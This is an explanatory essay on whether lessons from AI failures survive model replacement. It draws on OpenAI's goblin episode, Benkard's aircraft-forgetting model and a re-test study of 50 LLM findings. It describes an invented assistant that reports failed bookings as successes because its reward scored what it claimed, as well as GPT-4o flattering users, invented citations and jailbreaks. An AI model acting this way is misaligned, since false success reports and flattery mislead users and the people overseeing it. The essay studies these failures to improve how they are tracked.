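# Do lessons from AI failures stay valid when the model changes?

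## What is a lesson from an AI failure, and what changes when the model is replaced?

When an AI model misbehaves in public, the company that built it usually looks for the cause, fixes the fault and adopts a rule for avoiding it. A lesson from an AI failure is that rule and the knowledge behind it. The leading AI companies now replace their models every few months, and each new model is trained differently, so a rule that suited the old model may not suit the new one. This matters for iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive models to the public and learning from how each one behaves in use, because that policy assumes that experience with one model helps with the next.

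OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of the model GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Later versions used it even more. Engineers traced the habit to a reward signal, a score used in training to make some answers more likely and others less likely. They had designed this signal to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality and hadn't noticed that it also favoured metaphors with creatures in them. They removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so for that model they added a written instruction to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The instruction, which Gizmodo printed, forbade talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless the user's question plainly called for it.

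OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 24 April 2026. In September it announced it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT and Codex on 14 October, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (2026). The ban on pigeons may no longer be needed once the model is gone. But the engineers also learned that playfulness rewarded in one setting can spread to settings where nobody asked for it, and OpenAI still trains its models with rewards.

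### How developers make a chat model, and what surrounds it

The first stage in building a chat model is pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network on enormous amounts of text and other data until it becomes good at predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

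Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. The model first trains on example answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it then writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour, which nobody writes down in advance.

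What the public uses is the model plus a good deal of ordinary software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the two: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Three of the surrounding parts come up often in accounts of failures:

- the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation
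- memory, which stores details about a user and supplies them to the model in later conversations
- filters, which block harmful requests or answers

A developer can change any of these without further training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a January 2026 change to GPT-5.2's default personality as a system prompt update. That same month, OpenAI accidentally reduced how much GPT-5.2 reasoned at its "Extended" setting, and it restored the earlier level in February.

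An update keeps the pretrained network and redoes some of the post-training, or only edits what surrounds the model. A new generation brings new pretraining, or so much new training that the old model's behaviour becomes a poor guide to the new one's. Even so, the developer can reuse its reward signals, example answers, tests and system prompt. When OpenAI's engineers searched the example answers they had used for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Earlier models had written some of the material used to train later ones, and a verbal habit can pass that way from a model to its replacement.

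### One name, several models

Product names don't reliably show whether a model has changed. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, each with new post-training, all under the same name. In January 2025 it also moved the cutoff of the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024. The programmer Simon Willison, in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (2025), called the March 2025 update "a somewhat frustrating way to announce a new model". In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because the model had begun to flatter its users.

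So "GPT-4o did this" is an incomplete report without a date. Programmers who use OpenAI's API, the interface for other companies' software, can name the exact version they used if they choose a dated snapshot, which is a fixed version such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 or gpt-4o-2024-11-20. But the API has also offered the name chatgpt-4o-latest, which pointed to the newest version. OpenAI put a new model behind that name on 27 March 2025, so anyone who ran the same test under it in mid-March and again in mid-April tested two different models.

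A higher version number also does not show how much of a model's training is new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how companies develop their most advanced models, so outsiders often have to guess.

### The pace of replacement

The table shows how long four OpenAI models were in service. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's release notes and its schedule of model shutdowns for API customers.

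| Model | Released | Left ChatGPT | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 (August and November 2024 snapshots) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | no date in the November 2026 schedule |

GPT-4o spent 21 months in ChatGPT, while none of the other three models lasted more than about six. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6, which began to reach users on 9 July 2026, already had a retirement date by late November, when its replacement, GPT-6.2, was still rolling out.

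Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, follows the same trend more slowly. Going by the dates in its *Model deprecations*, the three Claude 3 models of early 2024 stayed available for roughly 17 to 25 months. The five 2025 models with set retirement dates are due to be available for 12 to 14 months.

Because of the gap between the last two columns of the table, a lesson can be out of date for some people and still apply to others. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, so the people who run ChatGPT could stop thinking about its quirks. A company that built a product on the GPT-5.1 snapshot has to deal with them until April 2027.

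Retirement also makes old lessons harder to check. Anthropic says one drawback of retiring models is that researchers lose access to them for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers a model learns during training) and hopes to make past models available again one day. Until it does, outsiders cannot compare how the old and new models respond to a prompt that once led to a failure.

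### From incident to lesson

A lesson forms when people observe a fault, diagnose it and fix it, and their organisation then adopts a rule for the future. In the goblin case, the observation came from users who complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and from a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and asked colleagues to count them.

OpenAI took months to diagnose why its models kept mentioning goblins. After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, staff noticed that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They then compared training outputs with and without creature words for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward scored the outputs with creature words higher. Goblins also appeared without the Nerdy setting, so the staff tracked both kinds of output during training. Mentions rose by nearly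 the same proportion in each, which is good evidence that the habit had spread from one to the other. By the middle of March, GPT-5.1, the model in which staff had first seen the fault, was no longer available in ChatGPT.

Developers can fix a failure without knowing what caused it. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a new snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI did not give a cause in its notice. A rollback like this ends the incident but leaves developers with very little they can apply to the next model.

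Software teams often stall at the last step, adopting a rule. In *Learning From Lessons Learned*, Sillito and Pope (2024) examined 13 public reports on service failures at companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack, and found that only 29 of the 50 lessons they extracted came with any planned action. Their study is preliminary and covers outages, not the behavior of AI models, and they acknowledge that some teams may have recorded their plans elsewhere. One participant they interviewed described another difficulty, saying that his team's lessons were often "extremely specific" to the incident and that the team struggled to find anything in them worth passing on.

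### Three kinds of lesson

When the model changes, it matters a great deal how specific a lesson is. An invented example makes the differences easier to see.

Suppose a developer runs a restaurant-booking assistant called Fern 2. After an update, diners start complaining that they arrive at restaurants that have no reservation for them. Fern 2 has been confirming bookings when the booking software had returned an error. The engineers discover that the reward signal in training scored only the assistant's final message, not the booking itself, and that a cheerful confirmation scored higher than an apology. They add a line to the system prompt telling Fern 2 to give the restaurant's confirmation number before it says that a table is booked, and the complaints stop.

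The engineers could write down any of the following:

- **Model-specific lesson:** Fern 2 stops announcing failed bookings if its system prompt makes it give a confirmation number.
- **Process-level lesson:** test every release against booking software that fails, and do not launch a version that reports success anyway.
- **Failure-class lesson:** a reward that scores what a model says it did, without checking what it did, trains the model to claim success.

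Now the developer replaces Fern 2 with Fern 3, whose reward signal does check the booking. The line about confirmation numbers may be useless, and the engineers can find out only by removing it and testing. The test with failing software is still worth running because booking software still fails and Fern 3 still has to report it. The failure-class lesson no longer describes how the model learned to make bookings. But that lesson applies whenever its cause is present, regardless of the model version, so it will become urgent again if the developer trains Fern 3 to negotiate refunds by telephone and has no record to check the result against.

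Broader lessons are harder to apply. An engineer can paste the model-specific lesson into a prompt within a minute, but the failure-class lesson doesn't specify what to change or by how much. OpenAI drew a lesson between these two in breadth from the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, when it decided that behaviour and personality problems could block a launch.

### Forgotten, outdated or not acted on

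A developer may stop using one of these lessons because people have forgotten it. The lesson would still help, but the engineer who knew it has left, or nobody can find the document. A lesson may also become obsolete because the thing it was about has changed, in which case the developer is right to drop it. OpenAI openly dropped obsolete guidance in August 2026, when it revised the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. It removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", meaning models that answer without first working through a problem in steps. Without that explanation, a reader comparing the two editions might have thought the passages were missing through carelessness.

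A third possibility is that everybody remembers a lesson and it is still valid, but nobody acts on it. People tend to confuse this with forgetting. Sillito and Pope describe engineers at a large technology company who met over lunch in the winter of 2018, after a configuration change had caused a failure that affected millions of users. Their report had already recorded the lesson as "configuration is code". At the lunch they designed a tool to build the lesson into the company's daily work, and one of them wrote up the design for management. Five years later nobody had started on it. In another incident Sillito and Pope describe, the responders decided against rolling back a recent deployment, and later described the episode as "less a lesson learned than a maxim ignored".

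Forgetting, neglect and obsolescence call for different responses. Better records help when a developer has forgotten a lesson, but not when everyone knows it and no one has the time or authority to carry it out. If the lesson is obsolete, better records can do harm by keeping an outdated rule in force. But a recurring failure looks much the same from outside whether the developer forgot the lesson or neglected it.

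A developer can also appear to have forgotten a lesson when it hasn't. When GPT-5.5 reached testers, it mentioned goblins often, even though OpenAI had already retired the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the engineers found the cause, so the lesson came too late for that model, though an outsider could reasonably have concluded that the company had forgotten it. This probably happens often, because new models are only months apart and the next one is already in training while staff are still working out what went wrong with the last.

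## How can forgetting a lesson be told apart from the lesson going out of date?

Economists have faced this problem when studying factories. A plant that makes the same product for years gets good at it. If its costs then start to rise, the workforce may have lost some of its skill, or the product may have changed so that the old skill no longer fits, and economists can't tell which from the rise alone.

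Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found a way to tell forgotten lessons from outdated ones in the production of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984 and gave him its labour records for all but the last 12. The hours per plane fell steeply at first. Plane number 112, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first plane took. The hours then rose again to a second peak at plane number 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

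The usual theory of learning can't produce a curve like that. Since the 1930s, economists have described learning in aircraft factories with the formula

L = A × E^β

where L is the labour that one plane needs, A is a constant, E is the maker's experience and β is a negative number. In the usual version, E is just the number of planes so far. That number can only go up, so L can only come down. Benkard found that the formula fitted the first 112 planes well, with labour falling by 30% each time the total doubled, but it fitted the full run badly.

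He tried several other explanations for the peak in hours per plane. Machinists went on strike in late 1977, but Lockheed was building few planes at the time, and the peak came more than two years later. Hours per plane also peaked along with output. If the cause had been idle workers kept on the payroll during the slump, hours per plane should have been highest when output was lowest.

The two remaining explanations were forgetting and a change in the product. Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and swings like that usually bring layoffs and then training for new staff. The union contract made this worse because senior workers could claim vacancies or displace junior workers, so a single opening could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs. Benkard calls the resulting loss organisational forgetting, though he points out that individual workers may not have forgotten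 anything. The product also changed. From 1978 Lockheed built the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo hold and galley, so some of what workers knew about the older planes did not apply to it.

### Benkard's equation

Benkard let experience shrink over time and gave each type of plane its own stock of it:

E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + output of this type + θ × output of the other type

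Here t counts months, and both output figures are for the previous month. The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply last month's experience by δ, the retention rate, to get what is left of it.
2. Add one unit for each new plane of the same type.
3. Add θ, the carry-over rate, for each new plane of the other type.

Suppose Lockheed has 50 units of experience with the L-1011-500, and last month it finished two planes of that type and one of the older type. With δ at 0.96 and θ at 0.7, its experience this month is 0.96 × 50 + 2 + 0.7 × 1, or 50.7 units. This figure replaces the simple count of planes in the learning formula. If δ and θ are both 1, the two are the same.

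Benkard estimated δ, the share of experience retained each month, at 0.96, so about 61% remained after a year (0.96^12). He estimated θ, the share that carried over to the new model, at 0.70, which means the first L-1011-500 needed about 25% more labour than another plane of the older type would have. He found this carry-over surprisingly low for two similar planes built in the same plants, and he treats it as an upper limit on what would carry over to a completely different aircraft.

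When Benkard left out θ and assumed that all experience counted fully for both types, his estimate of δ dropped to 0.952, which means that Lockheed retained 55% of its experience after a year instead of 61%. The L-1011-500 had arrived at about the time when forgetting was already pushing hours up. An equation with no term for the change of product attributes the whole rise to forgetting, so it overstates how much Lockheed forgot.

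An error of six percentage points a year is modest, but the L-1011-500 was only a variant, it made up a fifth of the planes, and Lockheed kept building the older type alongside it. An observer could make a much larger error about a company that switches completely to a new type.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm has 100 units of experience with a product, stops making it, and starts on a new one a year later. At Benkard's rates, 61 units remain after the year, and 0.7 × 61, or about 43, are useful for the new product.

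Suppose an observer sees the firm's experience fall from 100 units to 43 in twelve months and doesn't know that the product changed. The observer would calculate a monthly retention rate of 0.93 instead of 0.96, and conclude that the firm forgot 57% of its experience in a year when it actually forgot 39%. The firm still has the other 18 units but has no use for them.

The size of the mistake depends on how long the gap is:

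| Gap between products | Experience left | Useful for the new product | Monthly retention rate the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 96 | 67 | 0.67 |
| 6 months | 78 | 55 | 0.90 |
| 12 months | 61 | 43 | 0.93 |
| 24 months | 38 | 26 | 0.95 |

Forgetting builds up month by month, while the 30% loss from changing products happens all at once. The shorter the gap, the more of the apparent forgetting is really obsolescence. At six months the two losses are about equal, because the firm has forgotten 22 units and another 23 no longer fit. Some AI models are now replaced after about six months. The aircraft rates probably don't hold for AI developers, but the arithmetic is a reason to doubt claims that a developer has forgotten something within half a year.

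An observer could just as easily make the opposite mistake, assuming that firms never forget. They would then set δ to 1, conclude that θ is 0.43, and attribute the whole loss to the new product. A single before-and-after comparison measures only the combined loss, which many different pairs of δ and θ would fit.

Benkard could tell forgetting apart from outdated lessons because Lockheed built both types of plane on the same production line. The hours needed to build the older type also rose, although that plane had hardly changed, which suggested forgetting. Over time the hours for the two types converged, as would be expected if the workers started with only part of the skill the newer plane needed and learned the rest by building it.

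### What other factories show

Benkard's figure of 0.7 is for one pair of planes, and studies of other products got very different answers. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly figures from 32 firms to study DRAM chips, the working memory of computers, from 1974 to 1992. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) looked at EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) used ten years of weekly data from a single factory that makes high-technology hardware components. The factory made five generations of its main product, often several at a time, and a range of quite different products.

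| Study | Change of product | How much experience carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Benkard | One airliner to a variant of it | About 70% |
| Irwin and Klenow | Each DRAM generation to the next | A meaningful amount in two of seven generations |
| Gruber | Each EPROM generation to the next | "Pervasive" carry-over |
| Egelman and colleagues | Older to newer generations of one component | A great deal, mostly in the new product's first year |
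| Egelman and colleagues | The main component to unlike products | None that they could detect |

Even for the two DRAM generations with a meaningful effect, Irwin and Klenow call the result only "marginally significant". A unit of experience with 4K chips was worth about 0.36 of a unit with 16K chips, and a unit with 256K chips about 0.13 of a unit with 1M chips. Their finding fits the industry's history, in which seven firms that had never made DRAMs successfully entered the market at the 64K generation, while five others left it.

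There is reason to be careful with these figures, however, because Irwin and Klenow had no cost data and had to infer costs from prices and market shares. Their equation also has no term for forgetting, so any forgetting by the chip makers between generations would show up as weak carry-over, which is the reverse of Benkard's problem.

Gruber's result is hard to reconcile with theirs, since both studies are about memory chips. He suggests that carry-over between generations could explain how Intel stayed ahead in EPROMs for so long. The results may differ because of the type of chip or the method. "Semiconductors" is too broad a category to have one carry-over rate, and "language models" may be too.

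The component factory offers the best evidence of how lessons carry over from one product generation to the next. Egelman and colleagues found no forgetting there. In the first year of a new generation, a unit of experience with older generations helped at least as much as a unit with the new product. Managers told them that engineers had developed quicker, more flexible ways of testing the older products and then used those methods on the newer ones.

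In the researchers' first estimates, the factory also seemed to learn less and less as it gained experience. This slowdown disappeared when they accounted for how many customised versions it was making for individual buyers. They warn that workers can also wrongly apply habits from one product to another. If researchers don't allow for this, the lost output can look like lost knowledge.

Something similar happened with the Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards built in huge numbers during the Second World War. The two estimates of organisational forgetting made before Benkard, one of them for wartime ships, implied that firms kept only 5–15% of their experience from one year to the next. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used National Archives records and accounted for which ships the yards were building. He found much lower rates of forgetting,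 which "may well be zero". His data were also better in other ways, so the mix of ships may explain only part of the difference.

Forgetting does happen, though. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains from ordinary experience and 13% of those from deliberate projects. But the gains from quality assurance did not fade, and knowledge built into technology lasted longer than knowledge held in people's heads or in routines. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) found that workers in one car plant were important for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge. They consider this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity.

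Knowledge can also get lost when the product stays the same and only its surroundings change. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, studied chip makers moving new processes from the development site to the factory. Some of what the engineers had learned was specific to the first site, so it was effectively lost in the move. Firms did better when the two sites had the same equipment and were close together. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, explain that these conditions help because making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, many of which depend on know-how that engineers can't easily reproduce on other machines. AI developers make a similar move when they put one model into both a chatbot and a coding tool, and a lesson from the chatbot may not hold in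 the coding tool.

Carry-over seems to depend mainly on how much of the work stays the same. The two airliners shared most of their assembly tasks, and the generations of the component had the same shape and purpose. The component factory's other products differed from the component in both shape and purpose, and nothing detectable carried over. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much stays the same, so a developer can learn more by listing what the old and new models share, such as reward signals, example answers and system prompts.

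### Three questions about an old lesson

For a lesson about AI, θ becomes a question about the model and δ a question about the organisation. Benkard didn't need a third term, because a worker who knows how to fit a door will normally fit it that way. A lesson about an AI model may do nothing until somebody changes a training run or delays a launch, so it is also necessary to ask whether anyone did. In order, the questions are:

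1. Does the failure still occur without the fix?
2. Does the organisation still hold the lesson?
3. Did the organisation act on it?

| Failure occurs without the fix? | Lesson still held? | Acted on? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Obsolete for this model |
| Yes | No | No | Forgotten |
| Yes | Yes | No | Neglected |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Still valid; if the failure has come back, the fix is inadequate |

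The model has to be tested without the fix. If it behaves well with the fix in place, either the fix is working or the model never needed it, and nobody can tell which by watching. Suppose the engineers behind Fern, the invented restaurant-booking assistant, want to know whether Fern 3 still needs the system prompt's line about confirmation numbers. They have to delete the line and run Fern 3 against booking software that returns errors. If Fern 3 reports the errors honestly, the line is obsolete.

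The engineers should run Fern 2 through the same test, also without the line. If Fern 2 invents bookings and Fern 3 doesn't, the model has changed. If neither does, the test probably isn't reproducing the original conditions, and the result can't show whether the lesson still holds. Like Lockheed's older plane, Fern 2 is the product that stayed the same. The comparison works only while the old model is available.

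The engineers also have to decide which lesson they want to test. Deleting the line tests only the model-specific lesson. Fern 3 might pass without the line because its reward signal now checks whether the booking exists. In that case, the line is no longer necessary because developers applied the failure-class lesson that rewarding a model for claiming success trains it to claim success.

A company can hold a lesson even if nobody there remembers the incident. If the test with failing software runs automatically before every release, the company still holds the lesson after everyone who worked on Fern 2 has left. It doesn't hold a lesson recorded only in a memo that nobody can find. To use a lesson in training, a developer must also learn it early enough. The goblin lesson came too late for GPT-5.5's training, but OpenAI acted on it afterwards by giving the model an instruction.

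An investigator needs evidence of a decision to answer the third question, such as a change to the training data or a launch someone held back. The engineers who wrote down "configuration is code" but never built the tool they had designed would pass the second question and fail the third.

People outside the company can answer only some of this. They can often test a model through the API without the product's system prompt, but they can't undo a fix that the company made in training. They also rarely see the internal records that would show who knew what. They can therefore say that an old failure has recurred, but they need evidence from inside the company to say that it forgot the lesson.

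A company can also forget a lesson that happens to be obsolete. This does no harm, but only by luck, because the company never checked whether the lesson still applied. *Managing Organizational Forgetting* distinguishes accidental forgetting, which usually loses valuable knowledge, from intentional forgetting, which can help a company. A developer who uses the three questions can drop a rule intentionally.

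In *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (2025), a paper on learning algorithms, Sanati, Lee and colleagues argue that a measure of forgetting must not count justified changes of belief. They prove that an ideal learner, one that follows the rules of probability exactly, can keep revising its predictions without forgetting anything. They also observe that a learner can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate drop in performance. Likewise, a year without a particular failure doesn't show that a company still remembers the lesson, because the conditions that cause the failure may not have come up.

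### Where the comparison with factories breaks down

Most of these economists measured cost or productivity, and a factory can improve both while its product gets more dangerous. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that the yards building Liberty ships achieved part of their rise in productivity at the expense of quality. An earlier version of the paper, Thompson (1997), measured quality at Calship, one of the largest yards, by the probability that a ship would develop fractures that threatened the crew's lives. Calship was learning fast if judged only by labour hours. An AI developer could likewise get quicker and cheaper at releasing models while forgetting lessons about safety, and a learning curve based on cost would show only progress.

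Studies of defects are more relevant here. NBER's *Learning by Doing* (2012) reports that average defect rates halved with each tenfold increase in total output at the car plant Levitt and colleagues studied. A car plant finds enough defects to plot their rate against output, but a serious failure of an AI model may be so rare that the developer never sees it in testing and learns of it only after millions of people have used the model.

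Benkard's equation also assumes that experience is lost at a steady rate. He thinks his estimates were stable partly because Lockheed hardly changed its production process once production began. AI developers change theirs all the time, and a model's behaviour can shift suddenly, as it did in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o overly flattering. In a very small experiment, Sanati and colleagues trained a simple neural network to classify points and then introduced new classes, and their measure of forgetting jumped as soon as they did. The experiment concerns what a network loses in training, so it can't show how often a chatbot's behaviour will change between versions. But it does suggest that a smooth decay curve is wrong for the model itself, even if it fits how staff forget.

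An average like 0.7 also doesn't show what happens to any single lesson. Building an airliner involves thousands of tasks, so it makes sense to say that 70% of the skill carries over. But one line in a system prompt may be either necessary or useless on the new model. A developer that keeps nine lessons out of ten has done badly if the lost one prevented serious harm.

Old experience can also do harm. Benkard's θ for the two planes was positive, so experience with one always helped with the other, but an instruction that corrected one model may make its replacement err in the opposite direction. And an obsolete lesson can become valid again if its cause returns. A lesson is therefore obsolete only for a particular version of a model, and the first question should be asked again when that version changes.

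## How long do reported failures of language models last?

Repeating the original test on newer models can show whether an old failure still occurs. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) did this for 50 widely cited findings about large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. They tested 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

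In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely made up a citation. Some models still invent citations.

### The Stanford re-test

The 50 findings come from papers that appeared between late 2022 and late 2025. Their topics include cultural biases, the handling of long documents, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests).

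For each finding, Queen and Zou compared the effect in newer models with the effect in the original paper, on a scale where 1 means the effect is as strong as the paper reported and 0 means it has disappeared. They fitted a trend line to the results by model release date and took its value on 30 September 2026. If that value was 0.2 or less, they classed the finding as expired.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
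|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; missing facts in the middle of a long text; inventing citations; giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Giving in to jailbreaks; inventing names of software packages; some social biases |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praise that follows the user's preference; favouring its own answers when acting as a judge; picking "random" numbers unevenly |

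A failure that counts as expired can still occur. The threshold for the 2023 finding is a fifth of 55%, or 11%, so the finding would count as expired even if newer models invented one citation in ten. The trend line also covers many models, and the effect can remain strong in some of them, so a company that depends on one model has to test that model.

In one case the effect reversed. Older models preferred AI-written abstracts of scientific papers, but the trend among newer models is toward human-written ones, so correcting for the old preference would now probably do harm.

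Губайловский's Russian press report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, gives an example from each end of the range. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem, but the stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. The six-week figure must be rough, because the study covers only 20 models in 26 months, or about one new model every six weeks.

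### How a 16-month average fits with 60% surviving for two years

Губайловский puts the average life of an effect at about 16 months and reports that about 60% of faults were still visible in new models two years after publication. These figures seem to conflict, because if faults last 16 months on average, most should be gone after 24.

Queen and Zou estimated a time to expiry only for the 22 findings that expired. The average therefore leaves out the other 28, whose faults are still around, although they do count among the survivors.

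In a hypothetical study, researchers follow ten faults for three years. Four disappear, after 10, 14, 18 and 22 months, and six remain. The four that disappeared lasted 16 months on average, and 60% of the ten were still present at two years. The researchers can't yet calculate the average for all ten, but it is at least 28 months, which is what it would be if the other six disappeared at the end of the third year.

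The real figures are consistent in much the same way. If 60% of the 50 findings survived for two years, about 20 had expired by then, nearly all of the 22 that have expired. This is approximate, because some findings were less than two years old in September 2026.

If 60% of failures are still visible after two years, the typical failure lasts longer than that, so the 16-month average understates how long a newly reported failure should be expected to last. The average includes only failures that have expired, and it will probably rise as slower ones expire. For example, a finding from late 2025 can be included now only if it expired within a year.

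Queen and Zou's headline figure includes findings that became substantially weaker as well as those that expired. They report that most findings had done one or the other within 15 months of publication. Of the 28 that had not expired by September 2026, 17 had become weaker.

All of these periods start when a paper was published, and the failure is always older than the paper. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, looked at two preprints from December 2025 and estimated that the newest model was already about three weeks old in one and about four months old in the other.

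Even the failures that disappeared outlasted many models. Some recent OpenAI models spent six months or less in ChatGPT, so a failure that lasts 16 months could outlast two of them in a row. A developer that discarded its lessons each time it retired a model would often do so too early. However, the trend lines combine eight developers, and a failure may disappear much faster at one company than at another.

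### Falling error rates and rising numbers of errors

A failure can become rare in the newest models and still do more harm each year. Turner (2026) notes in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that the leading models now invent citations at a rate at or near zero. But for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 refer to works that don't exist. The number had risen sharply since LLMs came into wide use.

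These results are compatible, because if ten times as many people use models that make a fifth as many errors, the total number of errors doubles. Some of those authors probably also used older or cheaper models. A journal editor in 2026 still needs the lesson about fake citations, even if the developer of the newest model has less use for it.

Research can also make an old failure look current, and readers may then adopt a lesson that is already out of date. Turner points to an article in the journal PLOS One that compared doctoral students with GPT-4o and drew conclusions about generative AI in general. The article came out in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a similar study of AI therapy, which tested models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku.

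### Why a failure can disappear from a test

Queen and Zou tested finished models, which include every fix from training, so a failure can expire while its lesson stays valid. If new models rarely invent citations, for example, the reason may be that developers now train them not to. For these 50 findings, 44% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of obsolete lessons than to an estimate.

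A model can also pass a famous test and still have the fault that the test revealed. Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", and a model could learn the answer from its training data without getting better at counting. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list this problem, known as contamination, among three hard problems in evaluating language models. A developer could check for it by asking the model to count letters in a word less often used as a test. Widely cited findings are especially prone to contamination because their prompts are well known.

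Researchers tend to cite striking results, and a result can be striking partly because of luck or the measurement method. A second test would then find a smaller effect, even on the original model.

Proponents of the "Artificial Hivemind" claim that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found more variety than the original paper had, but most of the models it tested were newer, so the models could have changed. The researchers therefore examined the original paper's data, 2,150 responses from 43 models to a request for a metaphor about time. They found no support for the idea that newer models had fixed the problem, which suggests that the original measurement had overstated the similarity.

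The most direct way to check a reported failure is to run the original model again, but developers have often withdrawn it by then. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) names fifteen models, ten of which were no longer available by 17 August 2026.

One bias probably works in the opposite direction. Papers take time to gather citations, so a paper about a failure that vanished within weeks would seldom make it into a sample of widely cited papers. The sample also favours failures that researchers can reproduce by sending a few prompts. Instability that develops in a chatbot over weeks of conversation with one user is much harder to test this way, and the 16-month figure may not apply to it.

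### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A model's test score can fall sharply even when the model hasn't lost any ability. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that they asked each version whether 500 numbers, all of them prime, were prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time, and the June version 2.4%.

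Some news outlets concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider. Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, suspected that GPT-4 had never been much good at recognising primes. Every number tested was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero. The update may have changed GPT-4's default answer. Narayanan and Kapoor found that GPT-4 responded differently to certain prompts and needed slightly different ones to do the same work, but they found no evidence that it had lost capability.

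The change still affected users of the model. Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that when a model changes, people have to rewrite prompts that used to work. The June version was harder to jailbreak. Zou thought it very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

The right lesson from the prime number results was that the test needed some numbers that weren't prime, and this is as useful to know when testing GPT-6 as it was with GPT-4.

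### Cheap tests across developers and releases

Re-running old tests shows whether known failures have faded. Researchers need to give many models the same tests to find out which behaviours are specific to one model, shared by one developer's models, or common across the field. Parikh (2026) did this in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, using fixed public prompts and models released over four years. The tests that use only an API cost a median of three cents per model.

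In one test, Parikh told 44 models to pick a word and reply with only that word. "Serendipity" was the answer at least once in four tries for 27 of the models, and the word made up 41% of all answers. When Parikh asked for a tree, 94% of the answers were "oak". Later Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok models were more conformist than earlier ones, although the latest flagship models have partly reversed the trend.

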